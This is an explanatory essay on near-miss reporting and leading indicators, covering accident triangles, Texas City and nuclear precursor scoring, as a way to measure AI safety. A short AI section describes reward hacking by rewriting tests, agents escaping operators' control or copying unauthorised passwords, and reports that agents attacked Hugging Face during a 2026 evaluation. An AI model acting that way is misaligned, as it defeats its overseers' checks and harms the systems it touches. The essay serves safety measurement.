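# Near-miss reporting and leading indicators as measures of AI safety before accidents

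## Why accident counts cannot measure rare failures

Near-miss reporting means recording and studying events that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical companies do this, and they usually also track leading indicators, which are measurements that change before anyone comes to harm, such as the share of safety valves that fail a test. Both practices exist because serious accidents in these industries are so rare that a manager who only counts accidents learns very little about how safe operations are now. AI developers face a similar difficulty, and US federal guidance of October 2026 already defines a near miss for AI systems.

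### A tank and its barriers

At a port, a pump fills a tank with flammable liquid from ships. The liquid is the hazard, the thing that can do harm. If the pump overfills the tank, the pressure rises and an alarm sounds in the control room. An operator hears it and stops the pump. If the alarm fails or the operator is elsewhere, the pressure keeps rising until a relief valve opens and sends vapour to a flare, which burns it off. The tank bursts only if the valve also sticks. The alarm, the operator and the valve are barriers, which are technical, human or organisational safeguards between a hazard and harm. A rule that the crew must test the alarm every month is an organisational barrier.

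A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because a safeguard held or by luck. Suppose a tank's alarm fails and the pressure climbs, but the relief valve opens as it should. This is a near miss. Had the tank burst and a fire injured people or wrecked the site, it would have been an accident. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, lists the opening of a relief valve as an example in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022). Not every definition requires zero harm. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), who studied near-miss systems for the US Department of Defense, include events with few consequences as well as those with none, and CCPS counts a chemical release below a set quantity as a near miss. These differences matter when someone compares the counts of two organisations.

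Suppose the alarm has been dead for a month, but no ship has called. Nothing has happened, so there is no near miss. The dead alarm is still one piece of a possible accident, which safety engineers call a precursor, meaning an event or condition on a known or plausible path to an accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the record of a workshop with experts from aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and health care, takes a similarly broad view. It describes near misses as fragments of an accident that people can observe without the accident. Other bodies, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, use "precursor" only for more serious events, such as the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two.

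If the port's staff report every flicker of the pressure gauge, the important reports get lost among the false alarms, but if they report only what crosses a high threshold, they miss the dangerous event that nobody thought to list. The National Academy of Engineering adds that it may be impossible to define a reportable precursor precisely for a young technology or one without a quantitative risk analysis.

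### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator measures harm or failure that has already happened, such as deaths, injuries or burst tanks. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends at least one of each for every important barrier. For alarms, the lagging indicator is the number that fail in use or on test, and the leading indicator is the share of scheduled tests that staff complete on time.

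Safety specialists disagree about whether near misses are leading or lagging indicators. HSE classes them as lagging because another control has already failed by the time, for example, a relief valve opens. CCPS accepts that a near miss is usually an actual incident and so could count as lagging, but notes that many companies treat a rising number of near misses as a warning and use it in place of a leading indicator. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator*, a chemical engineering paper, argues that companies pursuing leading indicators end up measuring obscure things that reveal little about the potential for a major accident.

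Much of this disagreement goes away once one specifies which event the indicator is supposed to precede. The relief valve opens after the alarm fails and before any fire, so its opening is a lagging indicator for the alarm and a leading indicator for the fire. The distinction can be slight even in HSE's own lists, which count alarms that fail on test as a lagging indicator and the share of pumps, hoses and other critical equipment that performs properly on test as a leading one. Under either label, it takes data to establish whether a plant with more valve openings is closer to a fire.

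### What a clean record is worth

Some invented numbers for the tank show why engineers go to this trouble. Suppose that the pressure rises too far ten times a year, that the alarm and operator together miss one rise in ten, and that the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred. The plant then calls on the valve about once a year, and the tank bursts about once a century. (The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently. Real ones often do not, since one power cut or one careless maintenance crew can disable several.)

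If the valve corrodes until it sticks one time in ten, the tank becomes ten times as dangerous and will burst about once a decade. There is still about a 90 per cent chance that it won't burst in the next year. A manager who counts burst tanks will see zero before the corrosion and most likely zero after it, while a programme of valve tests has a good chance of finding the change. HSE similarly complains that too many companies rely on failure data, and that pure chance often determines whether a failure causes a minor spill or a catastrophe.

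The general result is short enough to derive here. Let p be the probability of an accident in one trial, where a trial might be a flight, a surgical operation or a year in the life of one tank. If the trials are independent and p stays the same throughout, the chance of getting through n of them without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean record is therefore hard to square with a large p. To find the largest p that is still credible, statisticians conventionally ask which value would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

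(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate after n trials with no accidents. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 100 such operations can claim only that the risk of death is below about 3 per cent. The owner of the tank needs 300 tank-years without a burst to show that bursts happen less than once a century.

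After n trials without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the accident rate is about 3/n. This bound is weak because, however large n is, we cannot exclude a rate that would produce about three accidents on average over the next n trials.

### The driverless car

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked whether developers could demonstrate the safety of such cars by test-driving them. Their benchmark was the death rate for human drivers in the United States, where 32,719 people died in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles that the driverless cars would have to cover without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years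 to cover that distance.

That figure is an optimistic minimum. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, they would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so the demonstration would nearly always fail. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to answer harder questions, and repeated the exercise for injuries and crashes, for which the human rates are 77 and 190 per 100 million miles.

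| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

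Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of roughly 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Nobody believed the cars were that dangerous, but they had driven too few miles to rule it out.

The table also shows why lesser events are attractive as evidence. Crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so a developer can learn about crashes in months of driving, while learning about deaths would take decades. But people do not reliably record lesser events. Kalra and Paddock cite one study's estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported.

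*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the 95 per cent upper bound in later decisions, in order to be cautious, may make those decisions worse. The paper recommends combining the clean record with all other available information through a prior, which is a statement of how probable each possible accident rate seemed before the record came in. This is good advice for the tank, because valve tests and near misses can supply the other information. But with no accidents to go on, the resulting estimate depends heavily on the prior, which somebody has to justify.

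### Why AI makes the problem worse

The AI systems discussed here are mostly models that learn from large amounts of text and other data to produce language and code. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or using websites, with limited human direction. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep them from acting on outside systems. A sandbox is a barrier, like the relief valve. Developers and outside bodies also run evaluations, in which they give a model tasks and record what it does. During one of these evaluations, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

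Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to behave more like it did in the high-scoring attempts. Reward hacking is when a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing what was intended. For example, if a programming task counts as finished once all the tests pass, a model may learn to rewrite the tests and leave the program broken. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can search this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to tamper with the tests.

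The figure of 12.5 years of driving assumes that the car remains the same system throughout. AI developers replace their models within months. Each new version has new weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and often new tools and permissions, so on a strict reading n returns to zero at every release. A developer can reasonably argue that the new version resembles the old one and should inherit part of its record for familiar faults, but this argument is much weaker for accidents that the old version was not capable of causing.

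Agents accumulate trials faster than cars do, so developers can quickly get good statistics on common faults. But heavy use also means that even a very low accident rate can produce many accidents. Suppose an agent completes 30 million runs without a serious accident, which puts the upper bound on its accident rate at one in ten million. If customers then start a billion runs a year, a rate just under that bound would mean nearly a hundred serious accidents annually. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but copies of one model share its defects. An instruction that triggers a defect in one copy may trigger it in thousands at once, and any number of runs without that instruction would have given no warning. Finally, the calculation assumes that someone would have noticed an accident, which is a safe assumption for a fatal crash but much less so for an agent that has copied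 a password it was not authorized to read.

Some of the accidents that people worry about most may happen only once, but estimating an accident rate requires repeated events. Kalra and Paddock could set a benchmark because tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. No such record exists for agents that permanently escape their operators' control, and data from the first escape would come too late to be useful.

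The remaining evidence is lesser events and the condition of the barriers, and its value depends on two questions. One is whether lesser events predict greater ones. Working engineers mostly assume they do. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers, for example, tells plant staff that near misses indicate problems in the safety systems and that something more serious may follow if nobody corrects them. The National Academy of Engineering points to the Concorde crash, the Paddington rail crash in London and the explosion at a Morton Salt chemical plant, all of which came after near misses. It also warns of hindsight bias, the habit of seeing a disaster as inevitable once it has happened, and a list of disasters leaves out the near misses that led nowhere. The best-known attempt at a general answer is the accident triangle, an old claim that minor and major accidents occur in a roughly fixed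 ratio.

A count may also stop tracking the danger when the system being measured responds to the measurement. Counting failures doesn't change how fast a valve corrodes, but a manager whose bonus depends on a low count can discourage reports, and a developer can train a model until the behaviour that worried people no longer shows up in tests. In both cases the count falls, but the danger may be unchanged.

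## Whether minor incidents predict major accidents

The accident triangle comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked in industrial insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 accidents that could injure someone, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. In 1969, Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, used 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies to put the ratio at one serious or disabling injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Both men concluded that companies should focus less on the rare events at the top of the triangle and more on the common ones at the bottom. According to Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries long assumed, as Heinrich did, that only chance separates a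 near accident from an accident.

The triangle combines three claims: that minor and major accidents occur in a stable ratio, that they have the same causes (the common-cause hypothesis), and that reducing a company's minor incidents will also reduce its major ones. The evidence differs for each claim, and people who defend or attack "the triangle" often mean only one of them.

### Heinrich's data

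Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers, because his records are lost. Manuele (2011) reports in *Reviewing Heinrich* that even Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, had only the earlier editions to work from. Those editions describe the 330 accidents differently. In 1931 Heinrich wrote that they all had the same cause. In the second edition he instead called them similar accidents of the same kind, and in the third he added that they all involved the same person. He never explained the changes or mentioned any new data.

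The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, was the first to give a sample size, of just over 5,000 cases. If the ratio holds, ten in eleven of these accidents, or more than 4,500, injured nobody. Companies in the 1920s rarely recorded such accidents, so Manuele doubts that the database existed. He also points out that the ratio is absurd for some hazards. For example, a construction worker who steps backwards through an opening on the tenth floor is far less likely than that to escape injury.

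Heinrich's definitions cause as much trouble as the numbers. He counted any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation office as major, and noted that most of these were not deaths, fractures or amputations. A minor injury was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. The single major injury at the top of his triangle was therefore usually something such as a cut that needed stitches. Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work in the same year. The director took this as confirmation of the ratio, but all 31 cases were major injuries by Heinrich's definition.

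### The ratio

Later researchers found different ratios. Heinrich reported 300 harmless events for each major injury and Bird reported 600, while a 1985 West German study found 70,000 near accidents for each death. These studies define their categories differently, so some disagreement is inevitable. The ratio also depends on the type of work. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) gives the example of track maintenance workers, who mostly either get out of the way of a train or die, so their accident triangle has very few non-fatal injuries between the near misses and the deaths.

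A ratio of minor to major accidents could vary between industries and still be useful if it stayed constant within each one, but the evidence for that is mixed. Wright cites oil industry figures in which injuries that caused lost working time had a correlation of 0.66 with deaths, and injuries that only moved someone to lighter duties had a correlation of 0.47. These correlations are well above zero, but companies in the sample used different definitions, and larger companies will tend to have more of every kind of accident.

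The best evidence for the triangle comes from *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), which uses site-by-site data from more than 25,000 workplaces. Sites with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death over time, though the effect was weaker for milder incidents. The shape of the triangle also depended on how the researchers sorted incidents by severity. So minor incidents are somewhat predictive of deaths, at least across thousands of sites. This relationship is much weaker than a fixed ratio, and the manager of a single refinery can't use it to judge how worried to be about a bad month.

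### Shared causes

Heinrich's first edition included a chart in which major, minor and no-injury accidents had nearly the same mix of causes. He allowed only one cause per accident and, as far as Wright could tell, assigned every cause himself. The chart disappeared from later editions, and the 1980 edition, with Petersen and Nestor Roos as co-authors, rejected altogether the idea that the causes were the same. It pointed out that handling materials accounted for 25 per cent of temporary disabilities but only 6 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for a negligible share of temporary disabilities but 13 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities.

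Wright replies that "electricity" is a type of accident, not a cause, and that critics of the hypothesis have confused the causes of an accident with the causes of its severity. Suppose two train drivers each misread a red signal in low sun and pass it. One rolls to a stop on an empty line and the other hits a train. The track layout explains the difference in harm, but both drivers made the same error, and an investigator could have learned about it from either event.

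To test the common-cause hypothesis properly, Wright sorted 240 incidents from one British railway company into those that killed or injured someone, those that only did damage, and near misses. She classified their 750 causes using a list of 21 factors and compared how often each factor appeared at the three levels. Only three factors differed significantly: training, procedures, and errors made by people who lacked the knowledge to handle an unfamiliar situation. Wright called this qualified support for the hypothesis. She and Tjerk van der Schaaf published the review and the test as a journal article in 2004. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), a later study of Dutch trains that had passed red signals, found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses.

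This is decent evidence, but it has limits. The 750 causes are spread over 21 factors and three levels of severity, an average of about 12 per combination, so a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. The incidents also came partly from management investigations and partly from voluntary reports, which may describe causes differently. And the Dutch study compared signal-passing accidents with signal-passing near misses, which would be expected to have similar causes. Whether a driver's slip on a platform has any causes in common with a collision is a harder question.

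Andrew Hale, a safety researcher whose work Wright discusses, proposed replacing the single triangle with a separate one for each kind of event. The triangle for trains passing red signals would have collisions at the top and harmless signal-passings at the bottom, and slips on platforms would have their own triangle. On this view, only near misses that could have become serious are likely to share causes with serious accidents. The logic seems right to me, but someone has to decide which near misses could have become serious.

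Staff who used the British railways' confidential reporting scheme rated what their incident could have led to, and in a third of the reports they rated it as potentially fatal.

### Reducing minor incidents

Hale's separate triangles also show when a campaign against minor incidents will prevent major ones. Let n₁, n₂ and so on be the yearly number of incidents of each kind, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the chance that an incident of that kind becomes a fatal accident. The expected number of fatal accidents in a year is then

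M = n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …

If every incident has the same chance, s, of becoming a major accident, the expected number of major accidents, M, is proportional to the total number of incidents, and Heinrich's advice to reduce minor incidents works. If s varies widely between incidents, the total can fall while M rises. A hypothetical site might have 190 slips and strains a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatal, and 10 chemical leaks, each with a 1 in 100 chance.

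| | Slips and strains | Leaks | All incidents | Expected fatal accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 190 | 10 | 200 | 0.119 |
| Slips and strains halve | 95 | 10 | 105 | 0.110 |
| Leaks halve | 190 | 5 | 195 | 0.069 |
| Slips and strains halve, leaks double | 95 | 20 | 115 | 0.210 |

In the last row, the site has 43 per cent fewer incidents than at the start, but the risk of a fatal accident has risen by about three quarters. Nuclear engineers estimate something like s for individual events, but most companies that count incidents just add them up.

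National statistics also suggest that the ratio of serious injuries to all injuries is not stable. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book reports that over 40 years the overall rate of injuries in the United States fell by 80 per cent, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67 per cent. These most serious cases therefore became about 65 per cent more common relative to all injuries. The book presents this record as a partial failure, but Wright thinks it looks more like a success because both rates fell a long way.

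Manuele found a larger gap between the declines in small and large American workers' compensation claims from 1999 to 2003. Claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell by about a third as much as claims below $2,000, and claims above $50,000 by about a fifth as much. He concludes that reducing the frequency of injuries does not reduce severe ones equally. The figures support his conclusion, although workers may also have stopped claiming for small injuries, which would exaggerate the gap. He also quotes a 2004 bulletin in which DNV, a risk-management company, states that managing small incidents effectively leaves the rate of major accidents unchanged or even slightly higher.

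None of these figures isolates the effect of a campaign against minor incidents, because machinery, jobs and medical care changed over the same years. A proper test would run the campaign at some sites but not others and compare their major accidents. It would need a great many sites because major accidents are rare.

### Texas City

In chemical plants, the values of s differ enormously because most injuries have nothing to do with chemicals. Wright cites a 1993 study that found little or no correlation between lost-time injuries and accidental releases, within or between companies. Hale found that almost all the lost-time injuries at one Dutch chemical plant happened during activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs. The industry calls preventing such injuries "personal safety" and preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases "process safety".

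BP's refinery at Texas City, the third largest in the United States, had a very low rate of personal injuries before it exploded on 23 March 2005. In July 2004 its managers told BP's head of refining that the rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that the year's safety performance might again be the best ever.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation, operators were restarting a unit that makes a petrol component on the morning of 23 March. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower while the valve that should have let it out was closed. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The indicator showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off.

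The tower overflowed into a pipe that ran down its side, and the weight of liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the bottom from about 21 to about 64 pounds per square inch. Three relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum with a chimney open to the air. The drum, a 1950s design, had no flare to burn off what came out. Liquid shot out of the chimney, evaporated and formed a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

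An injury rate could hardly have warned of this. BP calculated its rate as the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, and counted a death the same as any other injury. Minor injuries such as twisted ankles and cut hands therefore made up most of the rate, and overfilling a tower didn't count unless someone was hurt.

Other records at the refinery looked much worse:

- Accidental releases of material from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this number but did not manage the site by it.
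- The share of process-safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004.
- In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over five years, the liquid rose above the range that its level instrument could measure. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records.
- The same chimney had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents. The refinery investigated two of them as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any BP database.

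The Texas City refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed the risk that someone would be killed at the site in the next 12 to 18 months. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's senior refining executives considered intervening but decided against it because personal injury rates had improved.

Such warnings look clearer in hindsight, but BP's Texas City refinery stood out before the accident. In August 2004 its process safety manager showed that the site accounted for more than 90 per cent of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year.

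BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Energy (2007), the panel found that BP had used injury rates to judge process safety, which gave the company false confidence that it had the risks under control. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well and can make people complacent. The federal workplace safety agency also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high, which drew attention away from places like Texas City. After the explosion there, it found 301 violations of the most serious kind.

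Five years later, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. BP had hired the rig from Transocean. EHS Today's *CSB* (2012) reports the Board's preliminary finding that both companies, along with trade associations and regulators, had judged offshore safety largely by personal injuries and deaths, such as those from dropped objects.

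### Indicators for process safety

The Health and Safety Executive's guide, HSG254, appeared the year after Texas City. A company using it first lists the ways a major accident could happen and the barriers against each. It then pairs a leading indicator with a lagging indicator at each barrier, which the guide calls dual assurance. For the tower at Texas City, the leading indicator might have been the share of level instruments that technicians checked before each start-up, and the lagging indicator the share of start-ups in which the liquid rose too high.

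The number of checks completed and the number of tower overfills are more informative together than either is alone. If technicians complete every check and the tower still overfills, they are checking the wrong things or checking them badly. A site that skips the checks and has no overfills has probably been lucky. At Texas City both numbers would have been bad, since technicians had not finished the instrument checks before the final start-up.

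In the United States, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union to write a common standard for safety indicators. The union walked out in 2009 because it thought industry had too many votes on the committee, and the Institute published the standard, RP 754, in April 2010. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the releases with the worst consequences, and Tier 2 covers lesser ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as a relief valve opening, and Tier 4 covers how well the company carries out its safety work, such as inspections and training. Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly as rates based on hours worked, and choose most of their Tier 3 and 4 measures themselves.

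The four tiers look like another triangle, and the standard shares some of its problems. In its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board welcomed the framework but objected that most sites would have too few Tier 1 and 2 events to measure anything. If a site averages one such event a year and its true rate then doubles, it still has about a 40 per cent chance of having one or none in the following year. Tier 3 and 4 events are more common, but each site defines its own, so they can't be used to compare sites. The Board also complained that the standard left out many smaller releases that could predict serious failures. The Institute has since revised the standard, so some of these criticisms may no longer apply.

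In *Thinking about Process Safety Indicators* (2009), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that the Baker panel and the Health and Safety Executive used "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. He thought companies should worry less about these labels and more about whether a number measures how well the barriers work. In one of the replies that *Safety Science* published with the paper, Johnny Dyreborg defended the distinction because a leading indicator implies a causal link to a later outcome, which researchers can then test. The two positions are compatible. A company can measure its barriers without deciding what to call the measurements, but if it claims that a number gives early warning, it should check whether accidents or other failures actually follow.

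### Tests for a valid indicator

An indicator of major accidents should measure events that can lead to one, such as high liquid levels in the Texas City tower, and not injuries such as twisted ankles. These events should also happen often enough for a change in their rate to be detectable. The rise from 399 to 607 releases is far larger than chance would normally produce if releases occur independently, but at a site that averages one Tier 1 event a year, it may take several years to detect that the rate has doubled.

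A leading indicator should change early enough for someone to act. A corroding valve can fail its test months before the plant needs it, but an investigation report came too late to protect the people in the trailers at Texas City. The indicator should also be hard to manipulate. The Texas City safety plan warned that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences, and the refinery's process-safety tasks fell behind after managers removed them from the bonus formula. Paying people to complete the tasks may have helped, but it may also have encouraged them to check off work they hadn't done properly, which was a known habit at the site.

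Two hypothetical chemical plants, North and South, each had six recordable injuries last year, all from falls, cuts and lifting. Each plant tests all 100 of its relief valves once a year. One valve failed its test at North, and eight failed at South. The usual safety report gives only the injuries, so the plants appear equally safe.

Suppose pressure rises high enough to need a relief valve five times a year at each plant. If the test results reflect the valves' true condition, a valve would fail when needed about once in 20 years at North and about once in two and a half years at South. Chance could account for some of the difference. If the valves at both plants were equally reliable, the nine failures would split at least this unevenly about 3.5 per cent of the time. The difference is reason enough to inspect South's valves now, and another year of tests would show whether it is real.

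The injury count can be ruled out as a predictor of major accidents because the injuries it records are not on the causal path to one. The valve tests detect a fault that is on that path, produce 100 results a year and can reveal corrosion before the pressure rises. However, a maintenance crew can manipulate the results by cleaning a sticking valve before testing it. Having an outside inspector test the valves exactly as they come off the pipes would make this harder.

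North's good result still covers only one barrier. At Texas City the relief valves opened, and the liquid that came through them fuelled the explosion. Even if every valve had passed its tests, the results would not have revealed the faulty level instruments, the missing flare or the trailers beside the blowdown drum.

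## Calculating how close an event came to disaster

A count of incidents gives a twisted ankle the same weight as an overfilled tower. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead tries to calculate how dangerous each event was. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme reviews events at American nuclear plants and estimates a conditional accident probability, the chance that an accident would have followed given that a particular precursor occurred. Here the accident is core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break up or melt. The programme began in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island, which closely resembled an earlier event at another plant.

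### The stuck valve

Davis-Besse, in Ohio, is a pressurized water reactor. Pumps circulate water through the core under such high pressure that it stays liquid far above its normal boiling point. The water gives up its heat in steam generators, which need a steady supply of other water, called feedwater. A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure and has a relief valve on top. If that valve sticks open, cooling water escapes through it. Operators can close a block valve in the same pipe, and emergency pumps can inject more water in the meantime.

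On 24 September 1977 a false signal cut off the feedwater to one of Davis-Besse's steam generators. The reactor coolant pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. The NRC's record sheet, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, attributes this to a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. According to the NRC, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch over about 21 minutes. Some of the water boiled, and the steam pushed up the level in the pressurizer, so the reactor looked full while it was losing water. The operators apparently relied on that level and interfered with the emergency injection. After 20 to 25 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open and closed the block valve. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and the event had no serious consequences.

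Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Its relief valve stuck open on 28 March 1979. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They saw the pressurizer level rise, worried that the system was filling completely with water, and cut the emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours. Much of the core was out of the water for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods.

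The Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection running. It also found their training deficient. Mike Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, defends the operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

Several people had recognised the danger. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, wrote in an internal memo that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly have uncovered the core if the reactor had been at full power. In January 1978, an official at the NRC, the regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, sent his own analysis to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Neither told the other plants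 what operators should do. The National Academy of Engineering states that Davis-Besse's managers shared the lesson with nobody outside the plant, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had investigated the event.

### How the NRC scores an event

American law requires nuclear plants to report safety-system failures and departures from their licence conditions. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, considers compliance nearly complete, because the NRC has inspectors at every plant and the penalties for not reporting are severe. The NRC's contractor screens the reports and keeps those describing events that could raise the risk of core damage, such as a reactor shutdown with complications or the failure of an emergency pump. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual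 Report* (2025), the screening removed 141 of the 165 reports issued in 2024.

An analyst then places each remaining event in an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong, such as a stuck relief valve or a loss of grid power. The diagram splits in two at each barrier, with one branch for the barrier working and one for it failing, and every route ends with either a safe core or a damaged one. Engineers estimate each barrier's chance of failure from operating records. For example, if a type of pump has failed to start 10 times in 1,000 attempts, its estimated chance of failure is 1 in 100.

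Next, the analyst enters what happened during the event. A barrier that failed gets a failure probability of 1. Barriers that worked or weren't needed keep their usual failure probabilities, because they might have failed on another day. The analyst also allows for the chance that the crew would have repaired something or found another way to cool the core. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each route to core damage and adds the results to get the conditional accident probability.

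Sometimes safety equipment breaks but isn't needed before it is repaired, as when an emergency generator is out of order for three months while the grid supplies power. The NRC then calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over those three months. If a second piece of equipment was also broken for part of that time, the analyst scores the overlap separately, because the plant was more vulnerable while both were unavailable.

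According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The threshold for a reactor shutdown can be higher, which keeps routine shutdowns out of the count.

Ten events qualified as precursors in 2024, and six of them involved faults affecting emergency diesel generators. There were 6 precursors in 2018, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019). The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. The scores span a huge range, as these examples show:

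| Event | Conditional accident probability |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975: an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle starts a fire that damages control cables | 0.4 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978: an instrument failure leads to loss of feedwater, and the steam generators boil dry | 0.3 |
| Kewaunee, 1975: resin beads clog the strainers of all the emergency feedwater pumps | 0.03 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: corrosion of the reactor's lid, along with other faults | 0.006 |
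| Davis-Besse, 1977: the relief valve sticks open | 0.001 |
| South Texas 1, July 2024: the plant loses power from the grid | 0.000004 |

The 1977 event at Davis-Besse scores just high enough to count as significant, yet nearly the same sequence destroyed a reactor core at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The score could still be right, because it measures the chance of damage on one occasion, not how often such occasions arise. Sattison thinks the urgency after that accident led the NRC to focus on conditional probabilities at the expense of ranking precursors by how often they occur.

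The score also depends on which facts the analyst holds fixed. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer was worried because he imagined the valve sticking in a reactor at full power instead of 9 per cent. NRC analysts sometimes make similar adjustments. When a hurricane cut off power to the St. Lucie plant in Florida in 1979, the reactor was already shut down, but the analysts assumed a 75 per cent chance that the event could have happened while it was running.

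### A worked example

Suppose a relief valve has stuck open and two barriers remain. Operators can close the block valve, and if they don't, the emergency injection can keep the core covered. Suppose also that the operators fail to close the block valve in time on 1 occasion in 100, and that the injection fails on 1 occasion in 20. (These numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, the conditional accident probability is

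1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000.

At Three Mile Island they were not independent. The operators thought that the relief valve had closed and the reactor was full, so they left the block valve open and also turned down the injection. Suppose that one in ten failures to close the block valve also defeats the injection in this way. In the other nine, the injection still fails 1 time in 20. The probability becomes

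1/100 × (1/10 + 9/10 × 1/20) = 0.00145,

or about 1 in 690, nearly three times higher. The event now counts as a significant precursor, although the operators are no more likely to miss the stuck valve than before.

A dependence like this is hard to measure directly. In 1,000 stuck-valve events, both barriers would fail an average of 0.5 times if they were independent, and about 1.5 times with this dependence. No plant has anywhere near 1,000 such events, and even that many would not reliably distinguish the two cases.

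Precursors from the whole industry can help show which failures are linked. The National Academy of Engineering points out that if two failures tend to occur together, precursors involving both will be more common than a model that assumes independence predicts. At Kewaunee, resin beads in a shared water supply clogged three pumps at once. If each pump failed independently 1 time in 100, all three would fail together only 1 time in a million.

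### Adding up the scores

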